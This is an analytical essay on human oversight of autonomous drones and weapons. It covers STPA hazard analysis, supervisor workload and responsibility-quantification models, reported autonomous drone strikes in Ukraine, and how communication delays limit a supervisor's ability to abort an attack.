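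In the second scenario, the fleet controller software revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes checking one version before the next arrives. If checking takes 30 seconds and a new plan appears every 20, the operator can either approve an unchecked plan or approve nothing. Johnson and colleagues require that constant updating never shut the operator out. One way to meet this requirement would be to freeze each plan for 30 seconds, but the operator would then be checking a plan based on older information.

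In the third scenario, the operator approves a plan in time, but it is out of date when the aircraft act on it, perhaps because the operator approved it far in advance or because interference delayed the message. The same problem arose at the airfield, where an authorisation stayed in force while a rescue helicopter took over a drone's track number. The solution there was to make the software cancel the authorisation. Johnson and colleagues leave designers to decide who is responsible for making sure that an approved command is still appropriate.

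The analysis produced 65 design recommendations and 64 open questions. So many open questions are normal at an early stage, when the design is still easy to change, but they also show how far the analysis is from a finished design. No operator tried the recommendations in the published study.

### The supervisor as a controller

If an analysis finds that the operator does not know that the task is urgent, an engineer still needs to know why. STPA originally offered little help with this because it modeled people and software as the same simple kind of controller.

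Thornberry (2014), in *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, added two ways a person can go wrong. The person may miss or misread feedback, or the controls may suggest the wrong action or fail to suggest the right one, which psychologists discuss in terms of "affordance". This brought his categories of cause to five. He tried them on a procedure that lets airliners change altitude over the ocean with less distance between them than usual. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, then added the influence of the organisation around the controller.

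France (2017) writes in *Engineering for humans* that these additions did not produce a method that was both widely accepted and easy to use. She wanted one that engineers and psychologists could discuss together. In *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021) summarise her method as three questions: how did the operator choose an action, what did they believe about the system, and how did they come to believe it?

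Suppose the airfield now has several patrol drones with cameras, and one supervisor checks what they find and approves their plans. The supervisor has approved one of these plans too late.

| Part of the model | What the analyst asks | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What was the supervisor trying to achieve? | To clear the oldest request first, as in training |
| Belief about state and mode | What did the supervisor think the drone was doing? | Waiting for approval, when it had already turned for home |
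| Belief about behaviour | What did the supervisor expect the software to do next? | Withdraw any plan that had gone out of date |
| Belief about the surroundings | What did the supervisor think was out there? | A hostile drone still some distance away |
| Updating of beliefs | Why did the supervisor not learn otherwise? | The change of mode appeared briefly while the supervisor was looking at another drone |
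| Choice of action | Why did approval seem right? | The plan looked sound, and the supervisor did not know that a refusal would bring a new one |

The remedy depends on the answer. A clearer display might correct the belief about the mode, but it would not help a supervisor who wrongly expected the software to withdraw old plans. The supervisor's beliefs about what the software will do deserve particular attention because they can be wrong even when the display is accurate.

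France developed the method with Thomas and engineers from General Motors. The engineers' slides, *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), apply it to a car that parks itself. In their example, the computer fails to react to an obstacle and the driver does not brake. The driver may believe that the system is on when it has switched itself off, or may have noticed the change without understanding it. A driver who understands the situation may still be waiting for the computer to act. The analysts also distinguish a driver who wrongly believes the way is clear from one who is unsure, because only the second is likely to check.

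Unsafe control actions were counted for four versions of the system. In the first, the computer only steers. The second adds braking, the third adds changing gear and accelerating, and the fourth adds watching for obstacles.

| What the computer does | Unsafe actions by the driver | Unsafe actions by the computer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Also brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Also changes gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
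| Also watches for obstacles | 44 | 28 | 72 |

Handing tasks to the computer barely changed the number of ways the driver could create a hazard. The most automated version even had the most, because new mistakes replaced the old ones. These counts do not measure risk, and that version could still be the safest. But they are evidence against the idea that a supervisor with less to do must have fewer ways to make a mistake. Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025) made this kind of comparison a design step in *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an Stpa-Based Approach*. They worked out what an aircraft's controllers must do, then compared ways to divide the work between pilot and automation.

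There is less evidence that France's model explains real behaviour. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) applied it to the loss of Air France flight 447, which stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, to show why the pilots' unsafe commands might have seemed appropriate to them. But France and Thomas already knew what the pilots had done, so their analysis could not show whether an analyst using the model would have foreseen those commands.

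Phillips and colleagues applied the model to an ongoing problem at a Dutch port, where lorry drivers kept ignoring signs that diverted them from closed container terminals. Using France's questions, the researchers found more than 400 causal scenarios for 92 unsafe control actions and designed 29 measures to address them. They then re-examined the problem using a different theory of cognition, which treats perception and action as one continuous activity. This suggested that some drivers might go to a closed terminal just to check whether it was closed, though the researchers had not yet interviewed drivers to test the idea. A drone supervisor might likewise approve a risky flight just to get a better view of the situation.

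### How many drones one person can serve

France's method lists workload, fatigue and time pressure only as things to consider. An analyst can write that "a tired supervisor approves the wrong plan" without knowing how tired the supervisor would have to be. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, includes the limits of attention in her version of the model and notes that people, unlike computers, cannot use all the data they receive. However, she replaces the controller's "current state" with a goal, arguing that the only states people have are consciousness and unconsciousness. Exhausted supervisors are conscious, so the analyst has to represent their exhaustion elsewhere in the model.

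The fleet diagram does not show the number of drones, but Johnson and colleagues cite earlier findings that one operator could directly control only four or five vehicles but could supervise about 12. The figure of 12 comes from an experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight. Their performance fell markedly when the number of missiles rose from 12 to 16.

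A simple estimate of capacity dates from the early 2000s, when Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University were studying how many robots one person could operate. They defined neglect time as the time a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it right again. The estimate is:

Number of robots = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

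Suppose each patrol drone can fly unattended for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of the supervisor's time. The estimated number of drones one supervisor can handle is 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6. The supervisor spends 10 seconds on each in turn and gets back to the first after 60 seconds, just as its 50-second neglect time runs out.

This calculation assumes that the supervisor can switch between drones instantly. If the supervisor needs another 5 seconds each time to work out where the drone is and what it was doing, the estimate becomes 50 ÷ 15 + 1 = 4.3, so the supervisor can handle only four drones. Cummings and her colleagues later revised the formula to account for such delays, including the time before an operator notices that a vehicle needs help.

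The formula also leaves the supervisor no spare time. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops significantly once people are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. On that basis, the capacity is 0.7 × 4.3, or three drones. If fatigue lengthened the switching time from 5 seconds to 10, the capacity would fall to 0.7 × 3.5, or two drones. The model can therefore account for fatigue, but only if someone has measured how much it slows the supervisor.

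Engagement decisions tend to come in bursts, so averages are a poor guide to them. Suppose three patrol drones each find a possible attacker at the same moment, and the supervisor must decide about each within 20 seconds. At 15 seconds per decision, the supervisor finishes after 15, 30 and 45 seconds, so only the first decision is in time. If the designers treat silence as refusal, the airfield may be hit. If they have the software launch unless the supervisor objects, two of the three engagements go ahead without anyone having decided on them.

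The formula's worst flaw for weapons is that it gives a higher number of drones the less time a supervisor spends on each check, regardless of whether the decisions are right. By this formula, a supervisor who approved everything after a 1-second glance could manage 50 ÷ 1 + 1 = 51 drones. Designers who want to use it would first have to establish how long a proper check takes, then treat that time as a minimum, even if supervisors get faster with practice.

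Better flying software also makes the estimate misleadingly high. If a drone could fly unattended for ten minutes instead of 50 seconds, the formula would allow at least ten times as many drones, but deciding whether an object was hostile would take as long as before.

### Sharing authority

Adding a second supervisor would reduce the first one's workload, but the two would then have to agree on who does what. Harrington's prompts include several ways this can go wrong. One controller may know that an action is necessary but assume that a colleague is responsible for it or has already taken it. A controller may also wrongly believe that the colleague has not acted and repeat a command that is dangerous when duplicated. Her case study was about the regulation of home medical tests, but the same confusion could arise in a control room where two people can abort an engagement.

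Aircraft crews face a similar problem when they work with unmanned aircraft. *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (Robertson, 2019) applies STPA to an unmanned aircraft that the US Air Force Research Laboratory wanted to develop as a fighter pilot's wingman. Robertson preferred STPA to fault trees because it also covers interactions between components. His concerns included security, since an enemy who gained access to the aircraft's imagery or communications could prepare a counterattack.

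A wingman that takes initiative does not fit easily into a hierarchy of controllers. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (2023), a set of conference slides, contrasts today's human supervisor, who sets a goal, watches and intervenes, with the members of a team, who set up roles and pass authority to one another. Kopeikin, who had co-written the fleet study, extended STPA to such teams in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024).

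His method looks for unsafe combinations of commands. At the airfield, one supervisor might send a patrol drone to take a closer look at an intruder while another launches an interceptor at the same intruder. Each command is safe in itself, but together they could put the patrol drone in the interceptor's path. An analyst who examined one command at a time might miss this.

The analysis is difficult because there are so many possible combinations of commands. A supervisor who can give or withhold each of three commands has 8 possible combinations. Two such supervisors have 64, and three have 512, before the analyst considers timing or context. Kopeikin's algorithm keeps the number manageable by first grouping the possibilities at a more abstract level. It directs the analyst to gaps in authority, overlaps, transfers from one controller to another, and mismatches.

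Kopeikin tested the method on crewed and unmanned aircraft working together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This suggests that the extra steps can reveal new causes, although a later analyst with a more detailed method would be expected to find more. The result does not show how often the new causes would matter in flight.

### The Norwegian swarm

Few published analyses of drone teams draw on observations of people operating them. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) studies a five-day certification course at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Trainees worked with up to three drones from a system called Valkyrie, which does surveillance and has also supported artillery and other fire in military exercises. They spent a day and a half in the classroom,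 a day in a simulator and the rest flying real drones.

The course divides control between two people. A mission operator assigns tasks and watches what the drones find, while a vehicle operator handles launches, landings and batteries. The trainees took turns in both roles. The researchers studied two sessions on 1 February 2024, using voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and discussions afterwards. Gusts interrupted one session, and the trainees completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud.

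They analysed these sessions with a version of STPA that examines nine elements of coordination, among them authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Three problems stood out:

- Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a colleague was giving an order or making a suggestion, especially when they switched roles. This delayed some tasks.
- Automatic messages such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed them, so that they missed information or responded late.
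- They were unsure which sensor the drones would give priority to and whether a drone would continue with its task.

The third problem arose even though the software behaved as designed. The automatic fallback procedures worked reliably when the drones lost contact or their batteries ran low, but the trainees were unsure what the software would do next. Analysts using France's model are meant to examine beliefs of this kind.

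Stensrud and colleagues propose clearer signs of who has authority, filters that put important alerts first, and training against opponents who react. They write that the resulting constraints directly improved the operators' predictability and the clarity of authority, but they report no measurements to support this. The observations show that these coordination problems occur, at least among trainees with a few drones. Two sessions are too few to show how common the problems are, and no participant had to decide whether to attack. The researchers also warn that simulators lack the time pressure and emotional strain of real operations.

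Their proposed alert filter also shows why one group's remedy needs checking against another's. Johnson and colleagues would add an alert whenever a task becomes urgent, but the Norwegian trainees already had more alerts than they could handle. A filter could make room for the urgent ones only if it judged urgency correctly. If it held back the message that a plan was about to go out of date, the supervisor would approve the plan too late, as in the first scenario of the fleet study.

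## Measuring how much the supervisor contributes

A supervisor who approves every plan on time still has no influence if the software would have produced the same result alone. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University use information theory to estimate how much of an outcome comes from the person alone. Their main example is a weapon that finds and classifies targets by itself but needs some human involvement to engage them.

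### Entropy and the human share

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a two-headed coin has none. Entropy is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once something else is known. Suppose an observer knows how the classifier labelled an object and has to guess what the supervisor did. If the supervisor always follows the label, the observer has nothing left to guess, and the conditional entropy is zero. If the supervisor sometimes overrules the label, some uncertainty remains, and Douer and Meyer attribute it to the person. Their measure is the ratio of this remaining uncertainty to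 the total:

Resp(Z) = H(Z / Y1 … Ym, Ya, Ys) ÷ H(Z)

H stands for entropy, and the slash inside the bracket means "given". Z is the action carried out, Y1 to Ym are the machine's measurements, Ya is its assessment of the situation, and Ys is the action it selects. The ratio is 0 when the machine's variables completely determine the action and 1 when the action is independent of them.

For a weapon with two possible labels and an operator who makes the final decision, Douer and Meyer reduce the formula to H(X/Y) ÷ H(X). X is the operator's choice to engage or abort, and Y is the label.

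### One classifier and three supervisors

This example applies the method to the invented airfield, using figures from Douer and Meyer's later experiments. Suppose 1,000 objects approach, of which 400 are hostile drones. A simplified classifier labels each object "hostile" or "not hostile" and is right about 87 percent of the time. It labels 425 of them hostile.

The first supervisor has a separate sensor that is as good as the classifier. The second has a poor sensor that adds little to the label, and the third sees only the label. All three may overrule the classifier in either direction, and each chooses the action with the best average result. As in the experiments, a missed hostile drone counts as twice as bad as a wrongful launch.

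| What the supervisor sees | 425 objects labelled "hostile" | 575 objects labelled "not hostile" | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label and a good separate sensor | Authorises 370, refuses 55 | Authorises 43, refuses 532 | 47% |
| The label and a poor separate sensor | Authorises 417, refuses 8 | Authorises 8, refuses 567 | 12% |
| The label only | Authorises 425 | Refuses 575 | 0% |

For the first supervisor, the uncertainty about the decision is 0.56 bits when the label is "hostile" and 0.38 bits when it is "not hostile". The weighted average is 0.425 × 0.56 + 0.575 × 0.38 = 0.46 bits. Without the label, the uncertainty is 0.98 bits, so the share is 0.46 ÷ 0.98, or 47 percent. The same steps give 0.12 ÷ 0.98 for the second supervisor.

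The share falls because a supervisor with weak evidence should overrule the classifier only when that evidence very strongly contradicts the label, which is rare. A supervisor with no other evidence never has a reason to overrule it. Yet the three supervisors authorise 413, 425 and 425 launches, so an observer could not tell from the number of authorisations which of them was contributing anything. Douer and Meyer cite a similar example from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in which an operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise fire whenever a light comes on.

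In Douer and Meyer's calculations, the human share drops below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good. If time is ignored, the share is the same whether the operator must press a button to permit an engagement or to stop one.

### Students and rectangles

These figures describe a perfectly rational operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether real people behave this way. In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, and for half the students they overlapped much more. A red or green square showed the verdict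 of an automated aid. Each student judged 100 items with an accurate aid and 100 with a less accurate one, and the researchers analysed the last 50 judgements with each aid.

In the second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two accurate aids. One almost never missed a defective item but flagged 65 percent of the good ones. Students in both experiments rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

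| Student | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

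Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, so they rose and fell together but were not necessarily equal. Less accurate students who had an accurate aid took a share more than 30 percentage points too high because they overestimated their own ability. In the first experiment, these students did worse than the aid would have done alone.

The last row shows that a supervisor can still have a lot to do when the machine is accurate. If the airfield's classifier were set to miss almost no hostile drones, it would raise many false alarms, and a supervisor who cared more about avoiding wrongful launches should overrule it often.

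The students' self-ratings also followed their measured shares closely, with a correlation of 0.94. However, the ratings depended more on how good the aid seemed than on what the students had contributed. Supervisors who report feeling in control may therefore be partly judging the machine.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge that a simple laboratory task may not represent complex work, and that most of their participants were engineering undergraduates. The students also learned immediately whether each answer was right, whereas a supervisor at the airfield might never find out whether a drone they had refused to engage was hostile.

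### A cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the formula to a cheese factory in Israel. Sensors on 30 milk tanks alert the control room when a tank is empty, and an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full tank is empty.

Operators estimated that they could judge a tank's state correctly nine times in ten. But the alerts were so reliable that even when an operator thought a tank was full, there was a 99.8 percent chance that it was empty. An unnecessary inspection cost 750 shekels and a ruined tank of milk about 5,000, so the best policy was to press the button at every alert, which made the operator's share in the decision zero.

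The result depends on the costs. If a ruined tank cost more than about 330,000 shekels, the operator should inspect whenever he doubted an alert, and his share would rise above zero. For a weapon, someone has to decide how bad a wrongful engagement is compared with a missed attacker before calculating the share.

The researchers also asked five employees about a case in which an operator had flushed a full tank. The operator they asked thought the one in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor they asked held him fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers largely agreed. Douer and colleagues suggest that outsiders judge operators too harshly, but the managers had a reason to blame him, since the shift supervisor in the case had filled the tank half an hour earlier and a call to him might have prevented the mistake. But the control room receives about 144 such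 alerts a day, and the operator could hardly have called about all of them.

### Judging a single event

A long-run average is of limited use for investigating a single accident, so *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the decision was given that information.

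In their example, a real signal is 72 percent likely based on the alert alone, but only 1 percent likely based on the person's own observation. Combining the two gives 8 percent, so the person ignores the alert. The signal turns out to be real, but by these measures the person still supplied 79 percent of the information and acted entirely reasonably.

The measure of reasonableness could help an inquiry distinguish a bad decision from bad luck, if investigators could reconstruct the probabilities. But it has a technical weakness, because it depends on the units in which the analyst expresses costs and benefits. In one near tie, Douer and Meyer rate the slightly worse option 78 percent reasonable. Multiplying every cost and benefit by ten would lower the rating to about 9 percent.

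### The share as evidence of safety

A high share of causal responsibility is poor evidence that a weapon is safe. A supervisor who ignored the classifier and decided each launch by tossing a coin would have a share of 100 percent, because its label would not help predict the decision. Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility, so a high share would at most be necessary for such control. They do not claim that it shows a weapon is safe.

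The supervisor's share can be zero even when the supervisor is ready to catch the classifier's first mistake. If both identified every object correctly, they would never disagree, and the share would be zero. The share also reflects how often the supervisor changes the outcome, regardless of what is at stake. Suppose the supervisor follows the classifier's label for 999 of 1,000 objects and refuses one launch, at an airliner labelled hostile. The share is about 1 percent.

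The calculation also requires known probabilities and stable behaviour, which an air-defence crew does not have. In the worked example, 40 percent of the objects were hostile, a far higher proportion than the Patriot crews faced in 2003. A supervisor's share measured in an exercise with many attackers might not apply to a quiet month or a tired crew. Douer and Meyer recommend limiting the calculation to stable periods, repeating it over time and testing how much the result changes with different assumptions. They add that a rough ratio of human to machine ability is often enough. Their advice is reasonable for comparing designs, but it does not help with conditions nobody thought to include.

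Douer and Meyer's weapon example assumes that the person's information is independent of the machine's, which is wrong when both rely on one camera. The simplified formula would then count the supervisor's second reading of the same picture as a contribution. The model also leaves out time, which Douer and Meyer defer to future work, so the share at the airfield would be the same whether the supervisor had eight seconds to abort or none.

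The model is more useful for diagnosis. A predicted share near zero suggests the supervisor has little to add, and the designers should provide another source of information or stop counting the supervisor as a safeguard. If the predicted share is 47 percent and the measured share is 5 percent, the supervisor has useful information but isn't using it, perhaps because of training, workload or automation bias. A measured share far above the prediction suggests the supervisor distrusts the machine too much.

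Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They expect future weapons to outperform people at many critical tasks, including distinguishing combatants from civilians, which would leave operators in place only to satisfy regulations. The model shows what would follow if this forecast is correct, but does not provide evidence for it.

### Causal and moral responsibility

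Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility, which they distinguish from a person's assigned duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. They warn that an operator who contributed almost nothing may still be blamed. However, a low share of causal responsibility does not always excuse the operator. A supervisor who never looked at the good information available would also have a measured share of zero, and most people would call that negligence.

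Blame also seems to depend on more than causation. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants, who judged humans and machines acting together in driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants put more blame on whichever agent had broken a norm, whether it was a human or a machine.

*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on authorship and generative AI, uses a related distinction from Nguyen and colleagues between causal and normative control. A person has causal control if they can technically intervene. Normative control also requires the intervention to be informed, justified and made by someone with the proper authority. The coin-tossing supervisor has causal control but not normative control.

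### Newer scores and checklists

Other researchers have tried to include more of these conditions. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a weighted score for human control, with illustrative weights:

| Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|
| Understanding the system | 0.25 |
| Predicting its actions | 0.25 |
| Overriding it in real time | 0.30 |
| Having time to intervene | 0.10 |
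| Auditing decisions afterwards | 0.10 |

The paper found no published basis for weighting these five dimensions. If the score is a simple weighted sum, it could hide a fatal defect. An interceptor with a perfect abort command but no time to use it could score 0.90, unless the assessor also marked down the override, which would count the same problem twice.

With a checklist, a good result on one item can't make up for a bad result on another. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command, uses one from Boutin and Woodcock. The checklist covers whether people understand the system and can monitor its reliability, whether they have defined its rules of use, objectives and restrictions, and whether they can judge if an attack would be lawful. It does not specify how much understanding or monitoring is enough, so assessors would still need tests and thresholds for each item.

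*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human command, partly because requiring close control can cancel the advantages of autonomy. This change would make the human contribution harder to measure. A commander who forbids launches over a town, or has the classifier's threshold changed, may influence hundreds of later engagements. If the software applies those decisions automatically, Douer and Meyer's formula attributes their effects to the machine.

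## Strike drones with delayed or lost communications

A supervisor with good information and sound judgement still cannot stop an engagement if the command arrives too late or not at all. This is an everyday problem in Ukraine. A small strike drone normally sends video to an operator, who steers it by radio. Both armies jam drones' radio links and satellite navigation.

Engineers on both sides have responded by moving functions from the operator to the drone. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes the Russian V2U, which navigates by comparing its camera images with stored images of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia adopted this method because jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable. On some other drones, the operator picks a target in the video and software steers the final approach, even if the picture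 breaks up. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in contact without radio.

Jamming is therefore a good reason to automate navigation and the final approach. Letting software select the target goes further, and two reports from the summer of 2026 concern drones whose software may have done this.

### The "Terminator" test

On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* reported that ten Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without a human choosing the targets. Some later summaries give the impression that this happened because the drones had lost their communications link. For example, Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes the drones as "cut off" from their communications and does not mention that the test had taken place two years earlier.

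The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report, the quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to fully autonomous control. They were to search a set area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and destroy whatever their software recognised as a target. The operators had no video and could not intervene. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. On his account, the drones were in a mode designed to work without a link, rather than having lost one.

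The evidence is thin. No footage of the attack exists, and the claim that soldiers died rests on a later inspection by piloted drones. Glavcom reports several dead soldiers and one destroyed truck, while Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two dead. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test, and its rules forbid full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules relaxed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, so he has a commercial interest in showing that the technology works. His account may be true, but it needs independent confirmation.

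Even if an inspection were reliable, pictures of the dead could not show whether a soldier was already wounded or trying to surrender when a drone attacked. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a weapon with no data link may leave investigators without operator logs or video.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The second case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings of a New York Times investigation.

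| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Russian drones of this type carried cameras and Nvidia minicomputers. | Reporters saw two that had not exploded and photographed the computers. Nvidia confirmed that it had made the one in the photograph. |
| The drones had no antennas for an operator's link, and none in the group of about six was transmitting. | Ukrainian experts and officials, including those who examined the wreckage |
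| A computer held pictures of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target. | Ukrainian experts who read its unencrypted memory |
| The drone chose its own final target, probably propane tanks. | Inference from the code and the missing antennas |

The last claim matters most and is the least certain. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish newspaper report, notes that missing antennas would not prove that a drone selects targets, because it could be following a programmed route. The conclusion depends on the code, which readers know only from the Ukrainian experts' description. The point of impact is also weak evidence, since the drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, said that if the findings hold, this is the first documented case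 of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

According to the investigators, a person had already directed the drone to that petrol station, and the software then chose what to hit there. This makes the weapon hard to classify. If the target was the station, the software only chose the aiming point, and the Pentagon might call the weapon semi-autonomous. If the target was a tank there, the software selected it and the weapon was autonomous. If a person did choose the station, a working link might not have saved anyone. An operator watching the video could have called off the attack when people came into view, but might not have wanted to after choosing a petrol station as the target.

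On the available accounts, the drones in both cases attacked without a link by design, and the last human decision came before the attack began, so neither case is evidence of what a drone does when its link fails in flight. More such cases may follow. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea.

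### Loop time

For drones that do have a link, the supervisor's power to intervene depends on loop time, the time from a change in the world to the effect of the command that responds to it. It is the sum of five parts:

Loop time = sensing + downlink + human decision + uplink + actuation

At the invented airfield, the interceptor flies for 12 seconds, the link takes 1 second each way, and an abort needs 2 seconds to take effect. Suppose also that the camera needs 0.5 seconds to register a change and the supervisor needs 2 seconds to understand it and press abort. The loop time is then 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6.5 seconds.

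The supervisor can act on a change in time only if it happens at least 6.5 seconds before impact, which means within the first 5.5 seconds of the flight. If the target identifies itself as friendly 5 seconds after release, the supervisor can save it. If it does so after 6 seconds, the interceptor will hit it even though the supervisor sees the signal and presses the button.

| Extra delay on the link | Loop time | Part of the flight in which a change can still be acted on |
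|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 seconds | First 5.5 seconds (46%) |
| 2 seconds | 8.5 seconds | First 3.5 seconds (29%) |
| 4 seconds | 10.5 seconds | First 1.5 seconds (13%) |
| 6 seconds | 12.5 seconds | None |

With six extra seconds of delay, the abort button can never work in response to anything that happens after launch. Every component may still pass its own test, because the button sends the command, the radio delivers it and the interceptor carries it out, but the abort happens half a second too late.

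An engineer who measures the delay when there is no jamming may also underestimate it. Interference makes radios resend messages, so jamming tends to increase the delay, and an enemy is most likely to jam during an attack. The abort is then slowest when the airfield is launching the most interceptors.

Two seconds for the human decision is optimistic. In 2000 the psychologist Marc Green reviewed studies of drivers and estimated that they take about 1.5 seconds to brake for something that suddenly enters the road. Drivers have one obvious response and are already looking in the right direction, whereas a supervisor may be attending to another drone. If the decision requires the 30-second telephone call to the operations office, the loop takes 34.5 seconds, almost three times the length of the flight, so any question that needs a call has to be settled before launch.

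Designers can shorten the loop by removing the human. If the interceptor's software decided when to break off, the loop would include only sensing and actuation, which take 2.5 seconds, so the interceptor could respond to changes in the first 9.5 seconds. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine follows similar reasoning. According to NDTV, it says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But the shorter loop helps only with changes that the software can recognise. The software could react to a friendly radio signal but, unlike a human operator, could not learn from a colleague that the survey team is flying today.

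A communication delay matters less on a longer flight. If a strike drone flies for 20 minutes with a loop time of 10 seconds, its operator can act on changes during more than 99 percent of the flight. But radio contact often fails near the end, when the drone descends behind hills or buildings and gets closer to the enemy's jammers. If the drone loses contact for the last minute, a pedestrian can walk about 80 metres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour can travel more than 800 metres after the operator's last chance to react.

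### Experiments on delayed control

Research on delayed control began with the prospect of operating machines in space. In the early 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked volunteers to handle objects with a simple remote gripper, with delays of up to about three seconds between a movement and its visible result. The volunteers used a strategy that became known as "move and wait", in which they made a small movement, waited to see where the gripper had gone, and then made another.

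It kept them accurate but made them slow, and the cost was predictable:

Extra time = number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

A task with eight waits, a delay of 3 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds takes about 26 seconds longer than it would without the delay. Move and wait works because a gripper and a block stay still while the operator waits. An operator steering a drone towards a moving target would lose either accuracy or the target, because the target would keep moving during each wait.

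Much shorter delays also matter when a person is steering. In 1993 Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware asked eight volunteers to move a cursor onto targets. With a lag of 225 milliseconds, movements took 64 percent longer than with almost no lag, and errors more than tripled. In 2014 Song Xu and colleagues had 16 medical students use a robotic surgery simulator with delays from zero to one second. Delays of up to 0.2 seconds had little effect, but the students found the tasks very difficult at 0.8 seconds and above.

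A signal relayed to a military drone by a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes about a quarter of a second in each direction, not counting processing time. Traditionally, US Air Force crews near the runway used a direct radio link to take off and land Predator and Reaper drones, and distant crews took control only once the drones were flying.

Sheridan and Ferrell proposed supervisory control, in which the person gives the remote machine a short-term goal instead of steering it. The machine carries out the goal using its own sensors, and the person then checks the result. This works well with long delays because the fast control loop stays inside the machine, and a choice between goals can often wait several seconds.

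None of these volunteers had to decide whether to call off an attack. The experiments are good evidence for automating a drone's steering on a slow link, but they do not show how well a supervisor judges a target from a picture that is several seconds old. The 2 seconds allowed for the decision at the airfield would have to be based on trials with the airfield's own crews, using the delays they would face under jamming.

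### Old pictures and late commands

The arrows in a standard control diagram do not show whether a message takes a tenth of a second or ten seconds, so an analyst who does not label them with the delays can miss several hazards.

If the link to the airfield's control room takes 4 seconds each way, a target flying at 25 metres per second is about 100 metres from where the supervisor sees it. The supervisor can't tell this from the video, because delayed video is as sharp and smooth as live video. Even a frozen picture of an empty car park looks the same as a live one. A suitable safety constraint is that the screen must show how old the picture is and cover it once it is too old to support a decision.

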